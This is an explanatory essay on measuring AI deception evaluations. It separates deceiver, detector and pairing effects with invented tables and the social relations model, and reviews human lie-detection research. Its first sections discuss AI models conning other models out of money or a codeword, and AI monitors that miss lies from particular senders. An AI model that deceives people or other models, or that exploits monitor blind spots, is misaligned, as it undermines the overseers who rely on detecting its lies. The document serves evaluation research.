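# Separating deceiver, detector and pairing effects in AI deception evaluations

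## Why one deception score mixes up two models and their pairing

A deception evaluation tests how well an AI model can mislead someone or tell when someone is misleading it. In many of these tests, both parties are AI models. One model tries to get the other to accept a falsehood, and the testers count how often it succeeds. Developers use this count to judge both how dangerous a model would be as a deceiver and whether it would make a good monitor, meaning a model that judges whether another model's statements or actions are deceptive.

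Each of those questions is about one model, but the count depends on two. If model A gets 90% of its lies past model Y, A may be a persuasive liar, Y may be easy to fool, or Y may be especially bad at detecting lies written in A's style. The 90% figure alone can't distinguish between these explanations. Psychologists faced the same problem decades ago when studying how people perceive one another, and they developed a test design and a statistical model to deal with it.

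### The same average from different causes

The simplest deception test has two roles. A sender makes statements that the testers know to be true or false, and a judge labels each one true or a lie. In the typical laboratory study of human lie detection, as Levine et al. (2021) describe it, people fill both roles, but models can fill them too. For example, the testers might give a sender model ten facts about an invented company, tell it to report five correctly and five falsely, and show the judge model only the resulting statements. The judge "believes" a statement only in the sense that it labels the statement true.

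Here the testers decide when the sender lies, so the score doesn't measure how often a model chooses to deceive. *Four Bridges* (2026) measures that in a game for several AI players. A model that rarely chooses to lie could still be very convincing when it does.

Suppose testers pair each of three senders (A, B and C) with each of three judges (X, Y and Z), all different models, and record the percentage of lies each judge believes from each sender. They use so many lies per pair that chance doesn't affect the results. The three tables below show invented figures. Each contains three 90s and six 45s, so the judges believe 60% of the lies on average.

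Here the senders differ:

| Lies believed (%) | Judge X | Judge Y | Judge Z | Sender's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender A | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Sender B | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Sender C | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Judge's average | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

A deceives every judge, and B and C do so much less often. Replacing one judge with another would not help, so an evaluator with these results should retrain A, delay its release, or at least keep it out of jobs where people can't check what it says.

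Here the judges differ:

| Lies believed (%) | Judge X | Judge Y | Judge Z | Sender's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender A | 45 | 90 | 45 | 60 |
| Sender B | 45 | 90 | 45 | 60 |
| Sender C | 45 | 90 | 45 | 60 |
| Judge's average | 45 | 90 | 45 | 60 |

Judge Y accepts nearly every statement as true, whichever model wrote it, so the obvious step is to stop using Y as a monitor. Ranking the senders would be wasted effort, and a safety report that called A a dangerous deceiver because 90% of its lies got past Y would be wrong.

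And here a few pairs are odd:

| Lies believed (%) | Judge X | Judge Y | Judge Z | Sender's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender A | 45 | 90 | 45 | 60 |
| Sender B | 45 | 45 | 90 | 60 |
| Sender C | 90 | 45 | 45 | 60 |
| Judge's average | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Every sender and every judge averages 60%, so the averages hide the fact that A fools Y, B fools Z and C fools X. The sensible response is to control the pairings, for example by having X or Z judge A, but never Y. If the operator cannot know in advance which sender will appear, two judges are safer than one because no sender here fools two of them, though an alarm that goes off when either judge objects will also flag more true statements. Extrapolating to untested pairings is also risky. Someone who had tested A only against X and Z would predict that Y believes 45% of A's lies, when Y actually believes 90%.

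The pair of A and Y scores 90% in all three tables, 30 points above the overall average, but for a different reason each time. In the table where the senders differ, A's own average is 30 points above the overall average, which is A's sender effect. In the table where the judges differ, the 30 points are Y's judge effect. In the table of odd pairs, A and Y both average 60%, the same as the overall average, so the 30 points are a pairing effect, which is what remains of a result for one sender and one judge after the evaluator removes chance and each one's general tendency. Real results will usually mix the three effects. For example, A might contribute 15 points, Y 10, and the pairing 5.

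Kenny (2020), in *The Atomic Structure of Interpersonal Perception*, measures the importance of each kind of effect by how much it varies. The more the senders' averages differ, the more it matters which sender an evaluator picks. A variance component is the part of the spread in results that comes from one source, such as differences among senders.

### Being believed and being caught

The tables count only lies, so they don't show how often judges believe the truth. In the table where the senders differ, judges believe 45% of sender B's lies. If they also believe 45% of its truths, they simply distrust B and can't tell its lies from its truths. If they believe 85% of its truths, they can tell the two apart fairly well. A sender therefore has two separate properties, credibility and detectability. Credibility, which psychologists also call demeanor, is how often judges believe a sender,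 whether it is lying or telling the truth. Detectability is how often judges correctly tell its lies and truths apart. Judges believe many lies from a sender with high credibility or low detectability, but only high credibility makes them more likely to believe its truths as well.

Judges have two corresponding properties. Credulity is how readily a judge calls statements true, whether or not they are. Ability is how well it tells lies from truths. Suppose half of all statements are lies, and judge Y believes 90% of lies and 90% of truths. It is right about 10% of the lies and 90% of the truths, or 50% overall, which is no better than chance. Judge X believes 45% of lies and 45% of truths, so it is right about 55% of the lies and 45% of the truths, also 50% overall. Replacing Y with X as monitor would catch more lies but raise an equal number of extra false alarms. If X instead believed 85%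 of truths, it would label 70% of statements correctly and be the abler judge. The advice to drop Y was therefore premature, because it depends on how the judges label true statements, which a count of successful lies does not include.

*Deceptively simple* (Wright, Berry and Bird, 2013) points out that even the percentage of correct labels mixes ability with credulity when there are unequal numbers of true and false statements. For example, a judge that labels almost every statement true will look skilled if nearly all of them are.

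### Why one fixed judge or one fixed sender is not enough

Many tests vary one side and hold the other constant. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card*, from February 2025, describes one such test, MakeMePay, in which one model plays a con artist and another plays the mark, who has just received $100. Different models played the con artist, but the mark was always GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Each pairing had 1,000 conversations, and GPT-4.5 obtained a payment in 57% of them, more often than any other model tested. In a companion test, MakeMeSay, the manipulator has to get the other party to say a codeword without arousing suspicion, and GPT-4.5 succeeded against GPT-4o 72% of the time. The victims in these tests hand over money or say a word instead of labelling statements, but each test still has a sender facing a single judge.

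A thousand conversations make the 57% precise, but they don't show how much of it is due to the deceiver, the detector or their pairing. If the evaluator had only judge Y, the results for A, B and C would be 90, 45 and 45 in both invented tables, the one where the senders differ and the one where a few pairs are unusual. A deceives every judge well in the first table but only Y in the second, and more conversations with Y could not show which is the case.

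The score itself is as uncertain as the ranking. Inspect, an open-source framework for testing AI models, includes a version of the con-artist game called *Make Me Pay*, in which the tester can use any chat model as the mark and choose its instructions. A "guarded" mark is warned that the other party will try to deceive it and told not to give anything away for any reason, while a "generous" mark has the goal of giving its money away as soon as possible. The same con artist would probably score very differently against the two. The mark is a test setting, like the length of the conversation, so a published success rate means little unless the mark's model and instructions are reported with it.

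The same problem arises when a test compares several monitors on lies from one sender. With sender A alone, the results for X, Y and Z are 45, 90 and 45 both when the monitors differ overall and when only a few pairs are unusual. Y may be a poor monitor, or a good one that misses A's lies in particular. Levine et al. make a similar point about experiments on people, where findings based on one or a few senders may be specific to those senders, however many judges take part.

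The same confound can arise when testing lie-detection tools. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) proposes testing them in two-player games that reward lying. If both players have the tool, or neither does, each should win half the time. If only one has it and it works, that player should win more, "provided each player is equally capable of lying". Otherwise, a better liar's wins could be wrongly credited to the tool.

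Separating the deceiver's effect from the detector's is even harder in games with many players when testers record only the final outcome, because a win depends on every player. In social deduction games, some players hide their role and the others try to expose them. *WOLF* (2025) criticises earlier tests built on these games for reporting who won and who was eliminated without labelling which statements were lies or which lies somebody caught.

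### Round-robins and the social relations model

To separate the sources, each judge must judge several senders, and several judges must judge each sender (Back and Kenny, 2010, *The Social Relations Model*). The invented tables meet this requirement with senders and judges from separate groups, which Back and Kenny call a block design. In a round-robin design, every member of a single group serves as both sender and judge with every other member. The largest experiment of this sort that Levine et al. knew of had 50 people. Each person answered eight short questions, lying on four of them, and judged the answers of the 49 others, for a total of 19,600 judgments.

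Nobody in that experiment judged their own answers. An AI model can easily be paired with itself, since it can write the statements in one conversation and label them in another. Results from self-pairings should be counted separately, because a model may react to its own style differently than to anyone else's.

A round-robin also gives each member two scores, one for deceiving and one for detecting, so researchers can test whether good liars are good lie detectors. Wright and colleagues built a game in which small groups of people took turns at both roles, partly to answer that question. Some recent tests of AI models also collect two scores. *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026) reports a success rate as attacker and a detection rate as victim for each of eight models. Two scores per model are better than one, but they separate deceiver, detector and pairing effects only if the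 models faced a suitable range of opponents.

According to Kenny, a round-robin needs at least four members to estimate the model's parameters, so the three-by-three tables are only illustrations. They also leave out chance, which has a considerable effect in practice. If a judge believes 60% of a sender's lies in the long run, a trial with 20 lies can easily produce anything from 40% to 80%. That variation could explain most of the pattern of odd pairs. Back and Kenny note that separating a real pairing effect from error takes at least two observations of each pair.

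The statistical half of the method is the social relations model, which splits round-robin scores into sender, judge and pairing effects. Kenny (2021) says he and Larry La Voie developed it in the late 1970s. Kenny, Stoto and Warner (1979) published an early paper on the method in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, and Kenny and La Voie set out the model in a 1984 book chapter. It was originally used to study everyday perception. Locke (2016), in *Social Relations Model*, illustrates it with a team of four in which A trusts B a great deal. This could be because everyone in the team trusts everyone, A is a trusting person, everyone finds B trustworthy, or A trusts B in particular. Psychologists call the judge the perceiver, the sender the target, and the pairing effect a relationship effect. The calculation doesn't require human members, and Back and Kenny list applications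 to dogs, mice and countries.

Studies of lie detection between people that use the model and its relatives have shown fairly clearly that accuracy varies more between senders than between judges. AI models may well be different. *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (Costa and Vicente, 2025) had ten models play every role in a small Mafia game, and detection accuracy ranged from 50.6% for the weakest judge to 85.7% for the strongest. The same kind of analysis is needed to tell whether that gap reflects the judges themselves, the models they played with, or chance. The question is which source of variation is largest when one AI model tries to deceive another, and whether it is the same as between people.

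## What studies of people found about judges and senders

When people judge whether someone is lying, the result depends most on how honest the sender seems and least on how good the judge is at spotting lies. Most of the evidence comes from two meta-analyses (studies that pool many earlier ones) by the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo. Their 2006 paper established how accurate people are on average, and their 2008 paper estimated how much individual judges and senders differ after allowing for chance.

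### An average of 54%

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled results from 206 documents covering 24,483 judges, who had to tell lies from truths in real time with no training or equipment. The judges labelled 54% of statements correctly, where guessing would give 50%. They recognised 47% of the lies and 61% of the truths. With equal numbers of lies and truths, this means they called about 57% of all statements true, so on average they leaned slightly towards belief.

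Few conditions move judges' accuracy far from 54%. Graham's *Deception detection research*, a survey written for philosophers, reviews the conditions that Bond and DePaulo compared. Accuracy was 53.3% when senders had a motive to succeed and 53.4% when they had none. Accuracy also differed little whether judges read, heard or watched the statements, and whether or not senders had time to prepare. Police officers and detectives did about as well as students. An earlier meta-analysis of 2,972 people found no correlation between judges' confidence and their accuracy. *I Told You So! Verbal cue beliefs are associated with truth detection*, published in January 2026, still gives accuracy as approximately 54%.

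An average of 54%, close to guessing, doesn't show how much individual judges differ. Every judge might be right 54% of the time, or one in ten might be right 90% of the time while the rest guess. If one applicant in ten is excellent, an agency hiring investigators should test them all and keep the best, but if all are equally accurate, testing would waste money.

### Removing chance from the spread

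Judges' scores differ within a study. The 2006 paper puts average accuracy at roughly 0.40 standard deviations of judges' scores above guessing. If that gap is 4 percentage points, one standard deviation is about 10 points, so a typical study would have many judges scoring around 44% and many around 64%.

Chance alone can produce a spread that wide, even among judges of identical ability. If a judge labels n statements and is right with probability p on each, the score has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.54 and n = 25, that is 10 percentage points, which is about the spread among real judges. This is also why Levine et al. found that the stability of results in this field depends more on the number of judgments than on the number of participants.

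Bond and DePaulo's correction relies on the chance part of the spread shrinking predictably as tests get longer, while real differences between people stay the same size. For each study, they took the observed standard deviation of the judges' scores and n, the number of judgments behind each score. They then fitted a straight line across all the studies, predicting the standard deviation from 1/√n. As a test gets longer, 1/√n approaches zero, so the line's intercept, called the measurement-corrected standard deviation, estimates the spread that would remain on an endless test.

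Suppose studies with 25 judgments per person show a spread of 10 points and studies with 100 judgments show a spread of 5. The values of 1/√n are 0.2 and 0.1, and a line through the two points reaches a spread of zero where 1/√n is zero, so the judges don't differ. If the spreads were 13 and 8 instead, the line would reach 3 there, and real differences between judges would account for 3 points of the spread. The method needs only the summary figures that researchers normally publish, so it can be applied to decades of old studies.

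### Judges hardly differ, and senders do

Bond and DePaulo (2008), in *Individual Differences in Judging Deception*, applied the correction to 142 documents with 19,801 judges and 2,945 senders. Mean accuracy was again about 54%. They estimated the real spread in each of the four properties that judges and senders have:

| Property | What the score counts | Corrected standard deviation (percentage points) | Reliability |
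|---|---|---|---|
| Judge ability | Statements the judge labels correctly | 0.80 | .07 |
| Judge credulity | Statements the judge calls true | 5.13 | .30 |
| Sender detectability | Correct judgments of the sender | 5.49 | .58 |
| Sender credibility | Judgments that the sender is truthful | 11.58 | .91 |

If judges' abilities follow a bell curve, a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points means that about 95% of people would score between 52.4% and 55.6% on an infinitely long test. Senders differ much more in how often judges believe them. The average is 57%, and the same calculation gives a range of 34% to 80%. Among people, then, replacing one judge with another changes accuracy very little, though a more suspicious judge will call noticeably fewer statements true. Replacing the sender can change the outcome a great deal. However, the sender figures partly reflect the particular statements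 each sender made, and later work suggests that the statements matter more than the people.

Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences, so .07 means that 93% of the variance in judges' accuracy was noise. Comparing the reliabilities of judges and senders is a little unfair because the studies had nearly seven judges for every sender, so a sender's score rests on more judgments than a judge's. The corrected standard deviations don't have this problem. *It's the deceiver, not the receiver* (Law, Jackson and colleagues, 2018) quotes other reliability estimates from Bond and DePaulo's research, including .13 for judge ability and .75 for sender credibility. These are less extreme, but judge ability is still the least reliable measure and sender credibility the most.

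The 0.80 estimate is probably too low. Real and chance differences combine by adding their variances (squared standard deviations), not their standard deviations. The points in Bond and DePaulo's plot should therefore lie on a curve that flattens near the vertical axis, and a straight line through them will meet the axis below the true value. For example, if the true standard deviation among judges were 3 percentage points and the studies used between 10 and 50 judgments per person, a line through the two ends of the curve would give about 0.9. It is therefore safer to say that judges differ by a few percentage points at most than by less than one. The other three estimates are too low for the same reason, so credibility still ranks far above ability.

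Bond and DePaulo also compared the best judges with what would be expected if all judges were equally able. The best judges in the studies scored 75.70%, while the best of a group of equally able judges would be expected to score 76.44% by luck. For example, if 25 people who are each right 54% of the time judge 20 statements, the best of them will typically get about 15 right.

Correlations between lies and truths support the same conclusion. If lie detection were a general skill, judges who are good at recognising lies should also be good at recognising truths. According to Law and colleagues, the correlation between the two in Bond and DePaulo's data was −.09. Differences in credulity lower this correlation, since a suspicious judge catches more lies and rejects more truths, but a strong general skill would have outweighed that effect. For senders, the correlation between how often judges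 believed their lies and how often judges believed their truths was .39. It would have been negative if senders had differed mainly in how transparent they were, because judges believe a transparent sender's truths and reject the same sender's lies.

Law and colleagues ran two new experiments to see whether judges would differ more under other conditions. In one, English-speaking students in Sydney judged 12 people speaking German, which none of the students analysed spoke fluently. People who are good at hearing or seeing emotion might stand out when judges can't rely on the words. In the other, 117 native German speakers did a similar task. Neither experiment found meaningful differences in ability, and the senders' characteristics again influenced the outcome more. The first experiment is weak evidence by itself, because chance alone gives scores on a 12-statement test a spread of about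 14 percentage points, enough to hide any modest difference in skill.

None of these figures covers pairing effects, because Bond and DePaulo worked from each person's average.

### Looking honest and being honest

People vary widely in credibility, and the communication researcher Timothy Levine has studied what makes some of them so believable. He used recordings from a staged cheating game, which Graham describes in detail. A student and a partner who secretly works for the experimenter answer trivia questions for money. The experimenter leaves the room after an emergency call, and the partner points out that the answers are in a folder on the desk. Afterwards, an interviewer asks the student on camera whether they cheated. Students who lie do so by choice, and they have something to hide, since they have just tried to defraud a federally funded project.

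Of 126 students in the first version, 30 cheated, and 18 of those denied it. Levine also persuaded seven of the honest students to record false confessions. He then showed 27 of the recordings to 127 new students. They labelled 56% of honest denials and 53% of dishonest denials correctly. They believed nearly everyone who confessed, so they labelled 95% of true confessions but only 12% of false ones correctly. Average accuracy over the four kinds of recording was just over 54%, which is close to chance, although accuracy on each kind of confession was far from it.

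Some students in these recordings seemed honest to viewers whether or not they were. In experiments from 2011, Levine and colleagues selected senders whom earlier viewers had usually believed or usually doubted, and asked other viewers to describe the senders' behavior. The believed senders were confident, friendly and engaged, and gave plausible explanations. The doubted senders avoided eye contact, answered slowly, fidgeted, looked tense, sounded unsure, used uncertain words and changed their manner during the interview. Levine treats these eleven features as one overall impression, the sender's demeanor. In *Research Highlights*, he says that this impression carries over from one audience to another, even across cultures.

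The 2011 experiments then sorted recordings by whether demeanor and honesty agreed. "Matched" senders were honest people who looked honest and liars who looked dishonest. "Mismatched" senders were honest people who looked dishonest and liars who looked honest. Suppose judges go only by demeanor, believing honest-looking senders 80% of the time and dishonest-looking senders 40% of the time. On matched recordings they accept 80% of the truths and reject 60% of the lies, so their accuracy is 70%. On mismatched recordings they accept 40% of the truths and reject 20% of the lies, so their accuracy is 30%. The judges have the same skill in both cases, and would score 50% on equal numbers of each kind of recording.

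The real experiments worked this way, and the choice of recordings explained up to 98% of the variance in accuracy. Levine (2019) notes that such designs can reliably push accuracy below chance. The 98% is so high because the researchers deliberately matched or mismatched demeanor and honesty, and used senders from the two ends of the scale. Among senders chosen at random, most would look neither very honest nor very dishonest, and matched and mismatched senders would partly cancel out, so demeanor would explain much less of the variance. The experiments do show that judges rely heavily on demeanor and that it can badly mislead them.

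If people judged only by demeanor, and demeanor were unrelated to honesty, they would score 50%. They score four points higher, which Levine, in *Deception and Deception Detection*, attributes to "a few transparent liars", a small minority who nearly always give themselves away. Graham describes people who blush bright red or laugh uncontrollably, and who sometimes can't finish the sentence. The 2006 averages can be used to estimate roughly how common such liars would have to be. If judges call 61% of statements true whether or not they are, they catch 39% of ordinary lies. To raise the total to the observed 47%, about 13% of lies would have to be obvious to everyone, or fewer if judges can detect any of the others.

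This account also explains why judges look so similar. Lies that everybody catches, such as those of a man who turns red and giggles, don't separate good judges from bad ones, and neither do lies that nobody can detect. On a test made up mostly of these two kinds, judges will score nearly the same even if some would do better than others on different lies. The argument's weakness is that it was worked out to fit a known average. If no liars were fully transparent but everyone's lies gave slight clues, the average could also be 54%.

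### Weak cues or poor judges

An older explanation for low accuracy is that judges look for the wrong things. Surveys seem to support it, because people all over the world say that liars avoid eye contact, and liars don't. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, tested this explanation with the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik had proposed in 1952. The model treats behaviour as a lens through which a judge sees whether someone is lying. In simplified form, it says

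accuracy = G × R(lying) × R(verdicts)

where accuracy is the correlation between verdicts and the truth. R(lying) is how well the sender's behaviour predicts whether the sender is lying, and R(verdicts) is how well the same behaviour predicts what judges decide. G is the match between the two predictions, so it is close to 1 when judges give each cue roughly the weight it deserves. The full equation has a further term for anything that the measured behaviour misses.

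Low accuracy can therefore come from a low G, which is the judges' fault, or from a low R(lying), which means that liars don't give much away. With invented values of 0.9 for G, 0.3 for R(lying) and 0.6 for R(verdicts), accuracy is a correlation of 0.16. Teaching judges to weight every cue perfectly would raise it only to 0.18, while doubling R(lying) would raise it to 0.32.

Hartwig and Bond analyzed 66 cues in 153 samples and found that judges' verdicts were most closely related to broad impressions of the sender. Judges were more likely to think a sender was lying if the sender seemed incompetent (r = .59) or ambivalent (r = .49). Eye contact was only weakly related to verdicts (r = −.15), although people in surveys often say that liars avoid it. The cues that judges used overlapped considerably with the cues that accompanied lying, with correlations of .59 and .72 in two separate analyses.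 Hartwig and Bond concluded that people rarely rely on the wrong cues and that accuracy is low mainly because the right cues are weak.

Levine (2022), in *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, agrees that cues are weak but objects that lens models treat them as independent when they tend to occur together. Someone who fidgets probably also hesitates and sounds nervous, so it is hard to say which of these a judge was responding to. This is a fair objection to the correlations for single cues, but it does less to weaken the broader point, which other evidence supports, that behaviour gives judges little to go on.

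A 2014 meta-analysis, also by Hartwig and Bond, seems to contradict that point. It found that statistical formulas using all the cues measured in a given study could separate lies from truths with 67.9% accuracy, far better than human judges manage. Levine (2018), in *Scientific Evidence and Cue Theories in Deception Research*, attributes this to overfitting, meaning that each formula was tuned to the same statements it was then scored on. When researchers measure a cue again with new senders, its effect usually shrinks or vanishes, and sometimes reverses.

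Levine illustrates why with a 2005 training experiment in which two senders each told four truths and four lies, and the researchers coded eight kinds of behaviour. Truths and lies differed on four of the eight, by 0.20 to 0.35 standard deviations, and in the opposite direction from what earlier research predicted. The two senders differed from each other on seven of the eight, by 0.41 to 2.72 standard deviations. A judge watching a stranger fidget cannot tell whether the stranger is lying or always fidgets. When people differ from each other much more than their lies differ from their truths, senders should vary more in credibility than in detectability, as Bond and DePaulo found.

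Training doesn't help judges much either. In pooled results that Levine cites, it raised the share of lies that judges caught from 49% to 55% and lowered the share of truths they accepted from 58% to 56%. With equal numbers of lies and truths, accuracy would rise by two percentage points and the share of statements judged true would fall by four. Training therefore increased judges' suspicion more than their ability to tell lies from truths.

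People do catch lies in daily life, but rarely by watching the liar. Graham describes a survey in which 202 students recalled a lie that someone had told them and how they found out. About 2% had relied on the liar's behaviour. Most had learned the truth from other people, physical evidence, a confession or a combination of sources. Levine also cites a trial at international airports in which security agents tried to identify mock passengers with a false story. Agents trained to look for suspicious behaviour caught 3% of them, while agents who asked about the content of the story caught two-thirds. That gap is far larger than any difference between individual judges in Bond and DePaulo's figures. It comes from letting the agents gather evidence, which judges in the standard experiment cannot do.

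### The dispute over exceptional detectors

The psychologist Maureen O'Sullivan held that people differ in how well they detect lies, and that a few, sometimes called lie detection "wizards", are exceptionally good at it. Some of the evidence came from her earlier work with Paul Ekman, which Science News' *Deception Detection* describes. About 500 Secret Service agents, federal polygraphers and judges watched ten one-minute clips of nurses who said they were enjoying a pleasant nature film. Half were actually watching gruesome medical footage. The Secret Service agents performed above chance.

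Bond and DePaulo replied to O'Sullivan in the same journal in 2008. Their data are some evidence against one defence of the wizards, that trivial laboratory lies give a skilled judge nothing to find. Judges varied just as little when senders were motivated to succeed and when the judges had professional experience. Bond and DePaulo limited their claim to people judging strangers in real time without aids.

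The argument also became personal, though the complaints on either side don't settle whether lie-detection wizards exist. In *A few can catch a liar, sometimes*, Charles Bond (2008) reported information that the published articles on two of Ekman's best-known studies had left out. In *Scoring and reporting*, Ekman, O'Sullivan and Frank took this as an accusation of incompetence in one case and of suppressing data in the other. They answered that Bond had relied on a "tortured" reading of an unpublished manuscript and had cited it without their permission.

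A large search for good judges will always find people with high scores, even if everyone is equally skilled. If 12,000 people each have a 54% chance of judging a clip correctly, about 240 of them will get nine or ten right on a ten-clip test. Only about five of those 240 would do it again by luck on a second test with new clips, so the best evidence comes from studies that tested the same people more than once.

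Gary Bond's *Deception Detection Expertise* (2008) reports the strongest such result for O'Sullivan's side. Bond showed students and law enforcement personnel recorded statements by paroled felons. Two correctional officers scored over 80%, and when he tested them again they scored 90%. They had no bias towards judging statements as lies or truths, so suspicion can't account for their scores. Luck is also unlikely to explain scores that rose on a second test, though two people are too few to show how common such skill is.

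Other retests found weaker evidence that some judges are consistently better than others. *Science News* quotes the psychologist Aldert Vrij on early findings from a study in which nobody was consistently good or bad: "Nobody is 80 percent overall." *The reliability of lie detection performance* (2009) reports five experiments in which university students took two tests a week apart. Their scores were highly stable when they watched children answer yes-or-no questions about a misdeed. When they judged adults giving true or invented accounts, doing well in one session did not reliably predict doing well in the other. The researchers tested whether the senders' age, the interview style or the type of lie explained the difference, and none did. Judges may therefore differ consistently on some material and hardly at all on other material, which a single pooled figure would hide.

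Bond and DePaulo's result is compatible with a small number of wizards. If one judge in 2,000 had a true accuracy of 90% and everyone else 54%, the standard deviation in true accuracy would be 0.80 percentage points, the same as their estimate. About ten of their 19,801 judges would then be wizards. An agency could benefit from finding one, but it would have to screen thousands of people and then retest the top scorers on new senders.

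## Whether the sender, the message or the pair matters in people

Bond and DePaulo's figures suggest that people differ a great deal as senders and hardly at all as judges, but later experiments complicate this. When researchers recorded several statements from each sender, most of the difference between senders disappeared. When people take turns lying and judging in small groups, they do seem to differ as judges. Friends also judge each other more accurately than strangers do, which neither person's general tendency as a sender or judge explains.

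### Why one statement per sender is not enough

Suppose 70% of viewers correctly label a statement by sender A and 40% correctly label one by sender B. A seems easier to read, but A's statement may have been an unusually easy one. Three more statements from each sender would settle the matter. These invented figures show two ways it could turn out:

| Correct judgments (%) | First statement | Second | Third | Fourth | Average |
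|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If senders differ: A | 70 | 68 | 73 | 69 | 70 |
| If senders differ: B | 40 | 43 | 38 | 39 | 40 |
| If only statements differ: A | 70 | 35 | 50 | 45 | 50 |
| If only statements differ: B | 40 | 65 | 55 | 40 | 50 |

The first column is the same in both cases. In general, if each sender makes k statements, the variance of the senders' average scores, leaving chance aside, is

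variance between senders + (variance between statements ÷ k)

A message effect is whatever makes a particular statement easy or hard to judge, apart from who made it. If each sender makes only one statement, the sender and message variances add together and no analysis can separate them. Extra judges don't help, because they all judge the same statement from each sender.

When each sender makes only one statement, detectability also depends on whether that statement is true. If half the senders in a study each tell one truth and the other half each tell one lie, Bond and DePaulo's averages imply that judges will be correct about 61% of the time for the truth-tellers and 47% for the liars. Detectability would then have a standard deviation of 7 percentage points across senders, even if they were identical in every other way. Bond and DePaulo estimated the real spread at 5.49 points, so judges'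 lean towards belief could by itself produce a spread of that size in any study with one statement per sender.

Studies with one statement per sender seem to be common. Levine et al. report that the median experiment in Bond and DePaulo's 2006 collection had 16 senders and 16 judgments per judge, which suggests about one statement from each sender. The first experiment by Law and colleagues had 12 speakers and 12 recordings. Their title credits the deceiver rather than the receiver, but the results of that experiment are equally consistent with the message making the difference.

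### Several statements from each sender

Sarah Volz and colleagues separated senders from messages in *Is It the Judge, the Sender, or Just the Individual Message?*, a reanalysis of more than 45,000 judgments. *Are some people better liars, or are some lies more convincing?* (Young, 2023) describes the material. Eighty students and staff at Miami University each made four statements on video. In two they told the truth, praising someone they liked and criticising someone they disliked. In the other two they lied, criticising the person they liked and praising the person they disliked. Almost 3,000 viewers each watched 16 statements, half of them lies, and said whether each was true and how confident they were.

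The viewers were right 51% of the time. They believed 71% of the truths and 69% of the lies. Differences between messages explained 21% of the variance in accuracy, and differences between viewers explained less than 0.01%. Senders did not differ in detectability.

Most of that 21% has little to do with clues in the messages. Whether a message was true or false accounts for 16.8 points of it, and viewers' tendency to judge messages true could produce nearly all of that. If each judgment scores 1 when right and 0 when wrong, and 51% are right, the total variance is 0.51 × 0.49, or about 0.25. Viewers were right about 71% of truths and 31% of lies, each 20 points from the average, so truth or falsehood contributes a variance of 0.20², or 0.04, which is 16% of the total. Viewers who called 70% of messages true at random would produce the same result.

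About 4% of the variance is left for everything else that makes one message easier to judge than another. That corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 10 percentage points, so if viewers catch 31% of lies on average, they might catch 10% of the most convincing and 50% of the least convincing. Messages do differ, but much less than one would infer from the 21%.

Senders can differ in how honest they look without differing in detectability, because viewers who trust a sender more judge truths more accurately and lies less accurately. The reanalysis found this kind of pattern, with the detectability of lies and of truths varying separately within senders. But Young reports very small differences in how often viewers believed each speaker, which conflicts with the wide spread in credibility that Bond and DePaulo found. Part of the reason may be that the speakers, all young adults and many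 of them psychology students, were too alike in attractiveness and social skill to differ much in credibility.

Judges differed widely in credulity and confidence but very little in accuracy. They accounted for 12% of the variance in whether they called a statement true or a lie, which implies a standard deviation in credulity of about 15 percentage points, around three times Bond and DePaulo's estimate. They also accounted for 46% of the variance in confidence, but the confident judges were right no more often than the rest. Their share of the variance in accuracy was 0.01%, which implies a standard deviation of half a percentage point. The true spread could be somewhat larger, because each judge rated only 16 statements, and even 3,000 tests that short can't rule out a standard deviation of about two points.

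The round-robin of 50 people that Levine et al. analysed, with eight answers from each person, gave a similar result for judges but not for senders. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 3 percentage points across judges, where chance alone would produce about 2.5, and 8 points across senders. If accuracy varied by 10 points across individual answers, as it seems to have done across the Miami statements, averaging eight answers per sender would reduce that variation to about 3.5 points. Adding chance would give an expected spread of a little over 4. The rest probably reflects real differences between senders, unless these answers varied far more than the Miami statements. The round-robin judges also heard each person eight times, so they could compare a lie with the same speaker's truths, whereas the Miami viewers saw each speaker only once.

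In the round-robin, judges varied slightly more in how often they believed others (9 points) than senders did in how often others believed them (8 points). Levine and colleagues note that this differs from Bond and DePaulo's finding that sender credibility varies most. The claim that judges hardly differ in accuracy has therefore held up better than the claim that senders matter most. How much the sender matters seems to depend on who the senders are and how much each says.

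### Are good liars good lie detectors?

If the same skill helps people to lie and to spot lies, someone whose lies are hard to detect should also be good at detecting lies. In *You can't kid a kidder*, Wright, Berry and Bird (2012) tested this with 51 adults in ten groups of strangers, nine of five people and one of six. Each person filled in a survey of opinions on topics such as smoking bans. The group then sat in a circle and took turns drawing a card with a topic and an instruction to give their real opinion or the opposite. The player spoke for about 20 seconds, and the others marked the statement true or false. The most believed player and the most accurate judge each won £50.

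Average accuracy was 54.1%, the usual figure. Across the 51 players, the better judges tended to be the better liars. The correlation between detectability as a sender and ability as a judge was −.348, which is negative because good liars are hard to detect. Wright and colleagues called the shared skill a "deception-general" ability. It was unrelated to intelligence, empathy or awareness of one's own emotions.

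The same laboratory repeated the game with 75 people in groups of five. *Good Liars Are Neither ‘Dark’ Nor Self-Deceptive* (Wright, Berry and colleagues, 2015) reports a stronger correlation of −.471, although average accuracy was 51.5%, no better than chance. The pause before speaking may help explain how good liars succeed. Players took longer to start when they were lying (5.5 seconds against 4.1), and those with a smaller difference were somewhat harder to detect. People who found lying more acceptable were also harder to detect, perhaps because they had practised more, but psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism made no difference.

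These correlations are surprisingly large if judges hardly differ. Random error in two sets of scores weakens the correlation between them, which on average can't exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. With Bond and DePaulo's reliabilities of .07 for judge ability and .58 for sender detectability, the limit is about .20. Either luck inflated both correlations considerably, or judges differ more in this game than in ordinary studies. The second experiment gives some evidence that judges do differ more. Each player judged 64 statements, so chance alone would give accuracy a standard deviation of about 6 points, but the observed figure was 9.4.

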